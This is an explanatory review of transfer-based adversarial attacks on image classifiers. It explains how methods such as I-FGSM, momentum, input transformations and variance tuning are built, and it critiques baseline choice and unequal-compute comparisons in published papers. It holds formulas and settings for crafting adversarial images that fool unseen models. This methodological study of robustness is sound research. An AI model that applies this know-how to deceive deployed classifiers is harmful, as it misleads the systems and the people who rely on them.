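# Comparing adversarial transfer attacks: old baselines, combined methods and selective reporting

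## How a transfer attack is built and scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In images, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. The most direct way to make one is to use the target model's weights to work out which pixels to change. A transfer attack does not need access to those weights. The attacker computes the altered image on a model they already have, the surrogate model, and then tries it on a different, unseen model, the victim model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, noted that an image built to fool one model often fools a second as well. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, add that the computation needs no trial queries to the victim, so the victim's owner has no suspicious traffic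 to flag.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a hundred transfer attacks. Most share one procedure and differ in a single replaceable component, such as a random resizing of the image before each step. This makes them hard to rank. A component can look strong only because it was compared with a weak one, and two papers can report different scores for an attack of the same name because they used different settings.

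### The basic loop

An image classifier $f$ takes an image $x$ and returns a label. A loss function $\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)$ measures how badly the prediction fits the true label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. Training changes the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The gradient $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss, and how steeply the loss would rise. Computing it for all pixels takes one forward and one backward pass through the surrogate. This pair of passes counts as one gradient computation, the main unit for measuring how much computation an attack uses.

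The attacker must also keep the change to the image within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, usually the most that any single pixel value may change. Many papers set $\epsilon$ to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale (written 16/255), and some set it to 8.

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, spends the whole budget in one step: it moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Kurakin and colleagues turned this into a loop, now known as iterative FGSM or I-FGSM:

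$$x_0=x,\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x_t),y)\big)\big\}$$

Each pass through the loop has four steps.

1. Run the current image $x_t$ through the surrogate and compute the gradient.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry, so that a steep slope and a shallow one count the same.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
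4. Clip: pull back any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original image or has left the range 0 to 255.

Much of the literature uses a budget of 16 and ten steps of 1.6. With these settings, a pixel value of 120 ends at 136, the edge of the budget, if the sign is positive in all ten steps, and at 126.4 if it is positive in seven and negative in three. The ten steps cannot exceed the budget, so clipping only has to keep values between 0 and 255. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which presents the test bench TA-Bench, instead uses 100 steps of size 1 with a budget of 8. A pixel that keeps the same sign reaches the edge after eight steps, and clipping holds it there for the remaining 92. This schedule requires ten times as many gradient computations as the first.

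The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning it succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label and is harder to transfer.

### Success on the surrogate and failure elsewhere

I-FGSM almost always fools the surrogate but transfers poorly to other models. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) ran it on Inception-v3, a standard image classifier of the time. All of the resulting images fooled Inception-v3, but only 22.8% fooled the closely related Inception-v4. One-step FGSM, a much cruder attack, had a lower success rate on Inception-v3 (72.3%) but a higher one on Inception-v4 (28.2%). Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with different models in their 2026 tests. I-FGSM reached 99.6% on its surrogate, ResNet-50, but only 7.5% on a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an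 image as a sequence of patches. FGSM reached 11.9% on the vision transformer.

Dong and colleagues explained this in terms of model training. FGSM takes a single large step as if the loss rose in a straight line, which fails over a long distance, so it "underfits" the surrogate. I-FGSM follows the surrogate's loss closely and settles on a local peak that other models may not have, so it "overfits". Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, give a fuller version of the analogy, which they credit to Lin and colleagues. The image corresponds to the weights being trained, the surrogate to the training data, and transfer to a victim to good performance on new data.

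The success rates alone do not establish that local peaks are the cause, but Zhao and colleagues give more direct evidence. They plotted success on victims against the number of steps for attacks with momentum, which the next part defines. Success levelled off within about ten steps, and further steps could lower it. When that happens, the image is still being optimised for the surrogate but is getting worse against other models, much as a model overfits when it trains too long on too little data. Whether or not the analogy explains the results, it has guided the design of attacks. People who train models reduce overfitting with better optimisers and with altered copies of the training images, and most components of transfer attacks are one or the other.

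### Where the components plug in

Zhao and colleagues sort these components by the place where they enter the gradient computation. With a general transformation $T$ of the image, the computation reads

$$g_t=\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\big(f(T(x_t)),\,y\big)$$

and it has four places open to change: the input $T(x_t)$, the model $f$, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ and the gradient $g_t$ itself. A change to the model might swap its activation functions for smoother ones, or route more of the gradient through the shortcut connections between layers. A change to the loss might drop cross-entropy and push the surrogate's internal features as far as possible from those of the original image. A separate family abandons the loop and trains a second network to produce altered images in one pass. Other reviews draw these borders differently, but the four places are enough to show how the parts fit together. The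 components that recur most often in comparisons act on the gradient or on the input.

**Momentum (MI).** Dong and colleagues replaced the current gradient with a running total of past ones:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\,g_t+\frac{\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x_t),y)}{\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x_t),y)\rVert_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

The total starts at zero. Dividing by the sum of absolute values puts gradients from different steps on one scale, and the decay factor $\mu$, usually 1, sets how long old gradients count. Suppose the scaled gradient at one pixel is +3, +2 and −1 over three steps. I-FGSM moves the pixel up, up and down. With momentum and $\mu = 1$, the totals are 3, 5 and 4, so the pixel moves up all three times. In Dong and colleagues' test, momentum raised the success rate on Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8% without extra gradient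 computations.

**Two look-ahead rules (NI and pre-gradient PI).** Both keep the running total and change the point at which the attack computes the gradient. NI, after the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's method for faster optimisation, first takes a provisional step along the accumulated momentum and computes the gradient there, at $x_t+\alpha\mu g_t$. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, asked whether the whole history was the best guide for the provisional step, and proposed to use only the latest gradient:

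$$\tilde g_{t+1}=\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_t+\alpha\,\tilde g_t),\,y\big)$$

The attack then adds this new gradient to the running total exactly as in MI. In the original formula, $\tilde g_t$ is the gradient at the previous provisional point, but Zhao and colleagues' version uses the gradient at the previous image.

The abbreviation PI-FGSM refers to two different attacks. Wang and colleagues used it for this last rule, as short for "pre-gradient guided momentum iterative FGSM". A year earlier, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had used it for the attack in *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network*. The patch-wise attack has no look-ahead. It enlarges each step by an amplification factor, which would push many pixels over the budget, so it cuts off the excess, spreads it over the neighbouring pixels and clips the result. This gives the alteration a blotchy texture instead of a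 fine grain. TA-Bench and Zhao and colleagues use "PI" for the pre-gradient rule, while the 2026 review uses "PI-FGSM" for the patch-wise attack, even though Xiaosen Wang is first author of both the review and the pre-gradient paper. PI scores from the review therefore cannot confirm or contradict those from TA-Bench or Zhao and colleagues.

**Input transformations** change the image just before the gradient computation and leave the rest of the attack loop unchanged. The aim is a perturbation that still works after the image is shifted, shrunk or darkened, and so depends less on exactly how one model processes it.

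| Component | What happens to the image before the gradient computation | A common setting |
|---|---|---|
| DI (resizing and padding) | Random enlargement, then a border that brings every image to one size | Half of all steps; from 299 pixels wide to a random width below 330, then padding to 330 |
| TI (shifting) | A shift by a few pixels | Up to 3 pixels in each direction |
| SI (scaling) | Division of all pixel values by a power of two, which darkens the picture | Five versions: 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 of the original values |
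| Admix (mixing) | Addition of a faint share of an image from another class | In TA-Bench, always together with SI |
| UN (uniform noise) | Addition of random noise to every pixel value | Noise between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ |
| DP (dropped patches) | Removal of the alteration, though not of the picture, from random patches | 16 × 16 patches, half of them dropped at each step |

A component such as SI can increase an attack's computation without adding steps. The original SI computes a gradient for each of the five darkened copies of the image and averages the gradients, so each step takes five gradient computations. Any of the other transformations can use several copies in the same way. In their search for good combinations, Li and colleagues gave every transformation a single random copy per step, so "SI" on TA-Bench takes a fifth of the computation of the original SI and is presumably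 weaker.

TI also comes in two forms. The original approximates the average gradient over many shifted images. A shifted image has nearly the same gradient, shifted by the same amount, so the attack computes one gradient for the unshifted image and then blurs it with a small kernel, commonly 7 × 7 pixels. Li and colleagues instead shifted the input at random, because they found this more effective than the approximation.

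**Variance tuning (VT).** Wang and He corrected each gradient with information from around the previous image. They drew $N$ noisy versions of the image, averaged their gradients, and subtracted the gradient of the image itself:

$$V(x_t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_t+r_i),y\big)-\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_t),y\big)$$

Each $r_i$ is uniform noise between $-\beta\epsilon$ and $+\beta\epsilon$. At the next step, the attack adds this difference to the new gradient before scaling the result and adding it to the running total. Wang and He used $N=20$ and $\beta=1.5$, so with a budget of 16 the noise can be as large as 24. Each step takes 21 gradient computations, one for the image and 20 for its noisy versions, so a ten-step attack takes 210, compared with 10 for MI.

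Written out in full, the corrected gradient at step $t$ is

$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x_t),y)-\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(f(x_{t-1}),y)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_{t-1}+r_i),y\big)$$

When the gradient changes little from one step to the next, the first two terms nearly cancel, leaving the average gradient over twenty noisy copies. UN with twenty copies computes almost the same thing. Gradients can change a good deal between steps, so experiments are needed to show how similarly the two methods behave, but the formula makes UN with the same number of copies a natural comparison.

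Wang and He also describe how the simpler attacks are special cases of the more complex ones, with a parameter set to zero or one. Setting $\beta=0$ removes the noise and reduces VT with momentum to MI. Setting $\mu=0$ reduces MI and NI to I-FGSM, and I-FGSM with a single step is FGSM.

### Two ways of keeping score

The commoner score is the success rate: the share of altered images that the victim misclassifies. For $N$ altered images $x'_n$ with true labels $y_n$ and a victim $h$,

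$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(h(x'_n)\neq y_n\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A higher figure means a stronger attack. TA-Bench reports the complement, the victim's accuracy on the altered images, averaged over victims. Lower means stronger.

Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 altered images on three victim models, which still classify 900, 800 and 700 of them correctly. The average victim accuracy is 80%, and the average success rate, the share of images misclassified, is 20%. On the same images, the two averages always add up to 100%. I-FGSM images from a ResNet-50 surrogate left TA-Bench's victims 87.79% accurate on average, which is a success rate of 12.21%. Li and colleagues also tested images from ten surrogates, each on the other nine models, and averaged the results across surrogates. For I-FGSM, the resulting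 accuracy was 91.58%, or 8.42% success.

They preferred accuracy because a meaningful success rate needs images that every victim classifies correctly before the attack, so adding a victim may require a new choice of images. A test by Zhao and colleagues supports this concern. They ran PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM that starts from a random point, against a model hardened by adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training set. The success rate was 22.1%, but the model also misclassified 22.2% of the unaltered images. PGD therefore achieved practically nothing, which the success rate alone does not show. Gao and colleagues subtracted such clean errors for one group of defended models. Many papers avoid most of the problem by choosing images that their main victims already classify correctly.

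Averages can also hide the effect of which models are included. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues reports an average over 13 models, including the surrogate, ResNet-50. On that average, I-FGSM scores 27.7% and FGSM 30.3%, a gap of 2.6 points. Without the surrogate, the scores are 21.7% and 28.7%, a gap of 7 points. I-FGSM's near-perfect score on the surrogate, which does not measure transfer, had hidden most of the difference.

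Two scores are comparable only at the same perturbation budget. When Li and colleagues doubled the budget from 8 to 16, average victim accuracy under I-FGSM fell from 91.58% to 83.71%, so the success rate nearly doubled even though the attack itself had not improved. Image preprocessing also affects the score, but less. Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop images, and when Li and colleagues skipped these steps, the 87.79% for ResNet-50 fell to 86.16%.

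### How components multiply

Because the components sit at different places in the loop, an attacker can combine many of them. Three transformations, DI, TI and SI, can each be on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 choices. Each attack also uses one of four momentum rules (none, MI, NI or pre-gradient PI), which brings the total to 32 complete attacks, including plain I-FGSM. A fourth transformation would make it 64. Additional settings also multiply the count. If TI can be off, a blurred gradient or a real shift, the 32 become 48. Testing just the original 32 from ten surrogates against nine victims each would produce 2,880 scores, and Li and colleagues searched a larger grid.

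New proposals keep adding to the number of attacks. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) introduced one update rule and added it to eight existing attacks, including MI and NI, which produced eight new variants. An attack that receives a new component is called the base attack, and researchers can choose which base attacks to test. In the toy grid, they could add a new on-or-off component to any of 32 attacks. If the results table has room for three of them, there are 4,960 possible selections.

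## Which rivals a new attack is tested against: variance tuning and later papers

The six papers below, published from 2021 to 2026, illustrate how researchers choose the rivals for a new attack, starting with the paper that introduced variance tuning (VT). They are too few to show how often researchers choose weak rivals, so an audit of the wider literature follows.

### The experiments behind variance tuning

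Wang and He compared VT with two older attacks, MI (2018) and NI (2020), because these transferred better than the attacks before them. They used four ordinary image classifiers as surrogates: Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101. Their victims were the same four models and three adversarially trained ones. They used 1,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet, a budget of 16 and ten steps. In every comparison, they ran an existing attack with and without VT. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding VT raised MI's success rate on Inception-v4 from 43.6% to 71.7%.

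They then inserted VT into attacks that already used an input transformation. With DI, TI or SI, it generally raised success by 10 to 30 points. The hardest test used all three at once, a combination that Lin and colleagues had tested in 2020 and that Wang and He described as the strongest transfer attack of the time. These are the success rates with Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

| Base attack | Inception-v4 | Same victim, with VT | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | Same victim, with VT |
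|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 43.6% | 71.7% | 6.2% | 17.5% |
| MI with DI, TI and SI | 85.4% | 88.6% | 45.2% | 64.7% |

VT's benefit depends on the attack it is added to. On Inception-v4, VT adds 28 points without the transformations but only 3 with them. On the adversarially trained victim, it adds 11 points without them and almost 20 with them. The old combination without VT also beats plain MI with VT, by 14 points on Inception-v4 and 28 on the adversarially trained victim, and needs fewer gradient computations per step (five, against 21).

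The reported gain also depends on which old attack is used for comparison. In their last experiment, Wang and He attacked all four ordinary models at once and tried the images on nine defences, such as filters that clean an image before the model classifies it. NI with VT and the three transformations averaged 90.1%. They reported a gain of 6.6 points over the same attack without VT, which measures what VT adds to that attack. The gain over the strongest old attack in the table, the MI version at 85.1%, is 5.0 points. With Inception-v3 as the only surrogate, the two gains are 17.2 and 13.5 points.

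These tables omit two relevant attacks. One is Admix, which Wang and He had posted as a preprint with two colleagues the same year and which they cite but do not test. The more important omission is a 2018 attack by Lei Wu and colleagues, which is very similar to VT and replaces each gradient with an average over noisy copies of the image. Wang and He neither tested nor cited it. The only simpler attacks in their parameter studies are MI and NI, so the studies show that VT beats using no noisy copies, but not whether it beats a plain average over the same twenty copies. The next section covers later retests that made that comparison.

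### Five later line-ups

Han, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, object to keeping only the sign of the gradient and rescale the gradient instead. Their attack also averages the gradient over the image and 12 noisy points, each drawn around the one before. They again compare their attack with MI and NI, and in one table with the 2018 noise-averaging attack. They describe VT in their review of earlier work but never run it, even though Kun He is an author of both this paper and the VT paper.

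Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) revised the paper under the same title, with a new rescaling formula. The main tables still compare rescaling only with MI and NI, but a side comparison adds Staircase, a 2021 attack that also refines the sign step. The two performed about equally. When added to MI with DI, TI and SI, rescaling reached 86.2% on Inception-v4 and Staircase 85.6%. On an adversarially trained Inception-v3, rescaling reached 67.5% and Staircase 70.7%. Neither gap means much, because the base attack's score on the adversarially trained model is 68.2% in one of the paper's tables and 64.7% in another. Han, Liu and colleagues claim that rescaling is faster than Staircase.

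More recent rivals appear in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Its attack, PGN, looks for an altered image where the loss is high and stays nearly level nearby, on the theory that other models are more likely to share a broad peak than a sharp one. At each step it draws 20 random points near the image, computes two neighbouring gradients at each and averages all 40. Ge and colleagues compared PGN with VT, with EMI (2021), which averages gradients at several points along the previous gradient's direction, and with RAP (2022), which also looks for level peaks. They ran each attack ten times and reported the spread of the results.

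Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, went further in the same direction. Their attack, AFA, combines two measures of how level the peak is: how much the loss changes nearby and how steep it gets. They test it against six rivals, all from 2022 or later.

In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) proposed PIA, an input transformation that redraws the image as if from another viewing angle. They tested it against SIA and BSR, two transformations from 2023 that cut the image into blocks and rearrange them, and against SID, which resizes the image at several scales. They describe SID as concurrent with their work. They also ran L2T and OPS, which search for good transformations during the attack.

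| Paper | Rivals | Transformations combined with the new attack | Surrogates and victims | Absent from the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and He (VT, 2021) | MI (2018), NI (2020) | DI, TI (2019), SI (2020) | Four ordinary models; victims: the same four, three adversarially trained models, nine defences | Noise averaging (2018), Admix (2021) |
| Han and colleagues (2022) | MI, NI; noise averaging in one table | DI, TI, SI | As above | VT, Admix, Staircase (all 2021) |
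| Han and colleagues (2023) | MI, NI; noise averaging and Staircase in side comparisons | DI, TI, SI | As above | VT, Admix |
| Ge and colleagues (PGN, 2023) | MI, NI, VT, EMI (2021), RAP (2022); SGM (2020) in an appendix | DI, TI, SI, Admix, SSA (2022) | The same four surrogates and seven victims, with a few additions | SIA, BSR (both 2023) |
| Zhang and colleagues (AFA, 2025) | RAP, PGN, GI-MI, FGSRA and NCS (all 2024), MuMoDIG (2025) | DI, TI, SI, Admix, SSA | Four convolutional networks and two transformers; victims: 13 ordinary models, four adversarially trained, nine defences, a commercial service | SIA, BSR |
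| Liang and colleagues (PIA, 2026) | DI, TI, SIA, BSR, DeCoWA, SID, L2T, OPS | DI, TI, SID, L2T, OPS and others | Four convolutional networks; victims: the same four, four transformers, 12 defence set-ups, three multimodal chatbots | VT, PGN and other gradient rules later than MI |

The last column should be read with the papers' dates in mind. SIA and BSR were only months old when Ge and colleagues wrote, so leaving them out is easy to excuse. Zhang and colleagues neither tested nor cited them in November 2025, when both were two years old. This omission matters because SIA and BSR are much stronger than some of the transformations Zhang and colleagues did use. In Liang and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, SIA averaged 76.0% and BSR 77.1%, against 60.0% for DI and 55.3% for TI.

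A new attack's lead can be much smaller against recent rivals than against older ones. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, PGN reached 90.6% on Inception-v4, 40 points more than MI, 16 more than VT and 6 more than RAP. PIA averaged 82.9% from ResNet-50, 28 points ahead of TI but only 0.7 ahead of SID. From MobileNet-v2, it led SID by 0.1 points. If Liang and colleagues had compared PIA only with attacks from 2019 or earlier, their tables would not have shown that PIA and SID are nearly tied.

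Liang and colleagues write that PIA and a mixture of PIA with SID outperform the state of the art. The mixture averaged 85.5%, but they also report that OPS alone averaged 93.2% in the same set-up. OPS uses 200 copies per step where PIA uses 20, so the claim holds for attacks with a fixed set of transformations, but not once searching is allowed.

A paper may include a recent attack but test it below full strength. Ge and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both ran RAP from Inception-v3 against the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, but the first group measured 31.9% and the second 8.3%. The set-ups cannot differ much otherwise, since PGN scored 45.3% and 46.2% against the same model. Zhang and colleagues mention only one change to RAP, which is that they added momentum. They also ran MuMoDIG without its input transformations, because AFA has none. They made both changes for fairness.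 Removing the transformations is a sensible way to compare two gradient rules, but the resulting score does not measure how strong MuMoDIG is as published.

### New plus old against old

All six papers lean on one kind of comparison. The authors take an existing attack $A$, insert their new component $N$ and report how much the success rate $S$ rises:

$$\text{added value}=S(A+N)-S(A)$$

A positive result is useful. It shows that $N$ does something that $A$ did not already do, and an attacker who has $A$ should consider adding it. It cannot show that $N$ is better than an older component $M$ that does a similar job. That takes a different subtraction:

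$$\text{advantage over a similar component}=S(A+N)-S(A+M)$$

The 2022 paper by Han and colleagues contains the numbers for both. $A$ is MI with DI, TI and SI, $M$ is the 2018 noise-averaging method, and $N$ is the new sampling and rescaling. The surrogate is Inception-v3.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base attack | 84.0% | 68.2% |
| With noise averaging (2018) | 86.9% | 86.3% |
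| With the new sampling | 91.4% | 86.7% |
| With the new sampling and rescaling | 92.6% | 87.3% |

On the adversarially trained victim, the new method adds 19.1 points to the base attack but beats the four-year-old alternative by only 1.0 point. Almost any averaging over noisy points would have produced most of the 19.1-point gain. On Inception-v4, the new method adds 8.6 points and beats the older attack by 5.7, even though it uses 12 noisy points per step and the older attack uses 20. A table with only the first and last rows would not have shown this difference between the two victims.

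Ge and colleagues added PGN to five transformations and compared each pair with the transformation alone. SSA, which alters the image's frequencies, averaged 71.4% over seven models, including the surrogate, and 78.0% with PGN. PGN alone averaged 76.7% on the same models, so SSA adds little to the pair. TI was the weakest of the five transformations on its own, at 46.8%, but with PGN it reached 81.1%, higher than SSA with PGN. All of these tests favour PGN, but they don't show whether VT or RAP would have gained as much from the same transformations.

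Two of the later papers did run that missing test. Zhang and colleagues combined AFA and its six rivals with the same five transformations, and AFA came out ahead. Liang and colleagues used SID for half of the 20 copies per step and varied the transformations used for the other half. The average was 85.5% with PIA in the second half and 83.5% with BSR and SIA. The number of copies was the same both times, so the 2-point difference is PIA's advantage over those two older transformations when combined with SID.

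To measure what each part of AFA contributed, Zhang and colleagues also ran MI with only an average over random points near the image added. They treated this as a starting point and did not list it among the rivals. From Inception-v3, it averaged 58.5% over the six victims in that test. In the paper's other tables, the averages on the same victims are 63.3% for PGN, 59.1% for FGSRA, 53.2% for NCS, 44.8% for MuMoDIG, 39.5% for RAP and 33.6% for GI-MI. Simple averaging therefore beat four of the six published rivals as Zhang and colleagues ran them. AFA reached 69.0%, a clear lead, but it computes four gradients at every random point instead of one, and took 2.4 seconds per image instead of 0.6.

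### An audit of past practice

Zhao and colleagues examined the wider literature in 2023 and found that about half of the papers lacked a fair comparison with similar attacks, and that none covered more than 11 attacks. The lack of fair comparisons is the more serious problem. As the noise-averaging row shows, testing against one well-chosen rival can be more informative than testing against several dissimilar ones, and a long list can still omit the attack most similar to the new one.

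The 2025 and 2026 papers, which came out after the audit, use newer rivals but not many more of them. Zhang and colleagues' comparison includes 11 attacks, made up of six rivals and five transformations, and Liang and colleagues' includes nine, counting MI. The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues covers more than a hundred attacks, and a later section gives its rankings.

### Why old baselines stay in the tables

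Wang and He took their budget, number of steps and choice of images from earlier papers, partly to align with previous work, and Han and colleagues say that they followed prior settings. Both groups describe MI and NI as popular attacks. These statements explain the shared settings. It is natural to infer that both groups also kept the same rivals so that readers could compare tables, but neither says so.

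In 2022 Han and colleagues wrote that Staircase slows an attack down too much for most complex uses, and they did not test it until the following year. The best timings come from Liang and colleagues, who measured 8.1 seconds per image for L2T, 6.3 for OPS and 0.7 for PIA on a single graphics card. Even L2T would therefore take only about two and a quarter hours per surrogate to process the usual 1,000 images. Running time is a weak reason to leave out one strong rival, though it is a good reason not to run every combination of components.

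Missing code makes some attacks harder to compare against. Zhang and colleagues provide the code for AFA on request, so anyone who wants to include AFA must ask for the code or rebuild the attack from its description. But missing code cannot explain why the gradient rescaling papers leave out VT, since Wang and He had published their code and one of them worked on both projects.

Two further reasons are inferences. The first is that the field has no agreed benchmark. TA-Bench appeared only in 2023, too late for the first papers here, and the two latest papers still use their own line-ups, which suggests that no benchmark has become standard. The second is that researchers have an incentive to choose weak rivals, which make a new attack look better. But motives can't be determined from a results table, and this explanation fits at least one case badly, because Han and colleagues would probably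 have beaten VT if they had included it.

The best argument for keeping old baselines is that they let readers compare new attacks across papers. In 2021 Wang and He measured a 43.6% success rate for MI from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, and in 2022 Han and colleagues measured 44.3%. Because these scores are nearly the same, a reader can cautiously compare the two papers' new attacks: MI with VT reached 71.7%, and MI with sampling and rescaling reached 83.5%. The gap of about 12 points is too large for such a small difference in set-up to explain.

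Readers can also use an old baseline to check whether two tables are comparable. One of the nine defences, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Against it, with all four surrogates and the three transformations, Wang and He reported 77.0% for MI with VT, and Han and colleagues reported 69.9% for their own attack. These figures don't show that VT is stronger, because the MI results also differed, at 68.1% in the first paper and 46.9% in the second. Something in the test had changed, and without MI in both tables nobody would have noticed. MI takes little compute, so researchers can keep it as a reference and still run the closest recent attack beside it.

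## Retests with equal numbers of gradient computations

Running an attack for ten steps takes 10 gradient computations with one copy of the image per step and 200 with 20 copies. A table that compares attacks after ten steps each, at the same step size and perturbation budget, can therefore look fair even when one attack used twenty times as much computation as another.

For an attack with $T$ steps, $N$ copies per step and $k$ gradient computations per copy, the cost per image is

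$$C=T\times N\times k$$

Most input transformations have $k=1$, while PGN has $k=2$.

Differences of this size are still common. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, ran existing attacks with the settings from the original papers. Those settings imply the following costs:

| Attack | Copies per step | Gradient computations in ten steps |
|---|---|---|
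| MI, DI | 1 | 10 |
| Admix | 15 (three mixtures, each at five brightness levels) | 150 |
| SIA, BSR, SID | 20 | 200 |
| VT | 20, plus the image itself | 210 |
| PGN | 20, with two gradients each | 400 |

Liu and Wang kept the original settings for fairness, which is defensible because each attack is then tested as its inventors designed it. But the scores then reflect the combined effect of the new idea and the extra computation. Two groups of researchers have tried to separate these effects by holding the number of gradient computations fixed.

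The number of gradient computations is a reasonable measure of work. When Liu and Wang raised it from 1 to 169 per step, running time rose roughly in proportion, from 0.07 to 13.07 seconds per image.

### Five copies for every transformation

Zhao and colleagues (preprint 2023, journal version 2025) retested five attacks: DI and TI (both 2019), SI (2020), and VT and Admix (both 2021). They counted VT as an input transformation because it adds noise to the image.

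Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet images, about five per class, that four convolutional networks all classified correctly. The perturbation budget was 16. Every attack averaged its gradient over five copies of the image per step, and they measured success after increasing numbers of steps instead of at one fixed number. They gave each attack only what they considered its core technique, leaving out anything its original paper had borrowed from other attacks.

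DI, one of the two oldest attacks in the group, did best. The table gives success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, first at a budget of 16 and then at 8. Each attack used 250 gradient computations per image over 50 steps.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI (2019) | 99.0% / 91.6% | 99.1% / 92.6% | 69.8% / 46.4% | 36.9% / 20.7% |
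| TI (2019) | 96.9% / 85.6% | 96.1% / 84.8% | 63.0% / 41.5% | 34.5% / 19.3% |
| SI (2020) | 93.8% / 74.4% | 85.6% / 64.0% | 61.8% / 40.4% | 29.5% / 16.3% |
| VT (2021) | 95.4% / 76.7% | 92.5% / 72.7% | 67.1% / 41.1% | 35.9% / 18.0% |
| Admix (2021) | 86.7% / 71.7% | 83.5% / 70.1% | 53.4% / 36.2% | 26.5% / 15.7% |

DI leads on all four victims at both budgets, but by varying margins. On DenseNet-121, it leads VT by 3.6 points at a budget of 16 and by 14.9 points at a budget of 8. At the larger budget, most attacks fool this victim nearly every time, so their success rates can't differ much. On the vision transformer, DI leads VT by only 1.0 point at the larger budget. Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments five times on 1,000 images and found standard deviations of up to 1.3 points for the attacks with random elements, so a 1.0-point lead means little by itself.

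They also write that both DI and TI beat the other three attacks in every setting. Their table supports this for DI but not fully for TI, since VT beats TI on two of the four victims at a budget of 16. VT also beat DI, by 19.1% to 16.1%, against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model.

The effect of unequal copies shows most clearly in a comparison with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim:

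- VT with 20 copies: 68.62%
- DI with one copy: 65.38%
- DI with 20 copies: 76.46%

VT leads DI by 3.2 points with the usual settings, but DI leads by 7.8 points when both use the same number of copies. The extra copies alone raised DI's result by 11 points. In 2021, an attacker with enough compute to run VT could have had a stronger attack by repeating DI's transformation from 2019.

Zhao and colleagues explain the advantage of resizing over noise with input diversity, meaning how much a transformation changes the surrogate's output for an image. They measured the change in the logit of the predicted class, the raw score a model computes before turning its scores into probabilities. Averaged over 5,000 images and ten runs, DI changed this score by 0.23 and Admix by -0.035, while TI changed it by only 0.0017, SI by 0.00039 and VT by 0.000091. DI has the highest value and the highest success,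 and Admix has the lowest of both. Zhao and colleagues add that the negative value makes Admix a poor transformation, because a good one should leave the correct label intact.

This explanation fits the two ends of the ranking better than the middle. TI's value is about 19 times VT's, yet at a budget of 16 the two attacks average almost the same success on the four victims (72.6% and 72.7%). SI's value is four times VT's, but SI does worse than VT on every victim. The value is also a doubtful measure of diversity, because rises and falls cancel in the average. A transformation that raises the logit by 1 on half of the images and lowers it by 1 on the other half would score zero, the same as one that does nothing. Ignoring sign, Admix's change is the second largest of the five. The retest is good evidence that DI beats the others with equal copies, but much weaker evidence about why it does.

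### Curves over steps

The number of steps can bias a comparison even if every attack uses one copy. Attacks with a momentum rule peak within about ten steps and can then get worse. The curves from Zhao and colleagues show that input transformations without momentum are still improving at that point. Stopping every attack after ten steps therefore favors the momentum attacks, while running them all for a hundred steps favors the others.

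The ranking of the momentum rules also changed with the number of steps. PI beat MI, but NI beat MI only in the first few steps. Zhao and colleagues then varied the number of past gradients that guide the look-ahead, from 1 (PI) to 100 (NI). Success fell as the number grew, which supports PI's use of the latest gradient alone. They also saw success decline with extra steps on a vision transformer and on PubDef, a model trained specifically to resist transfer attacks.

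In targeted attacks, MI and NI never passed 3% and still declined, while PI eventually reached 9.4%. The best number of steps therefore depends on both the attack and the attacker's goal.

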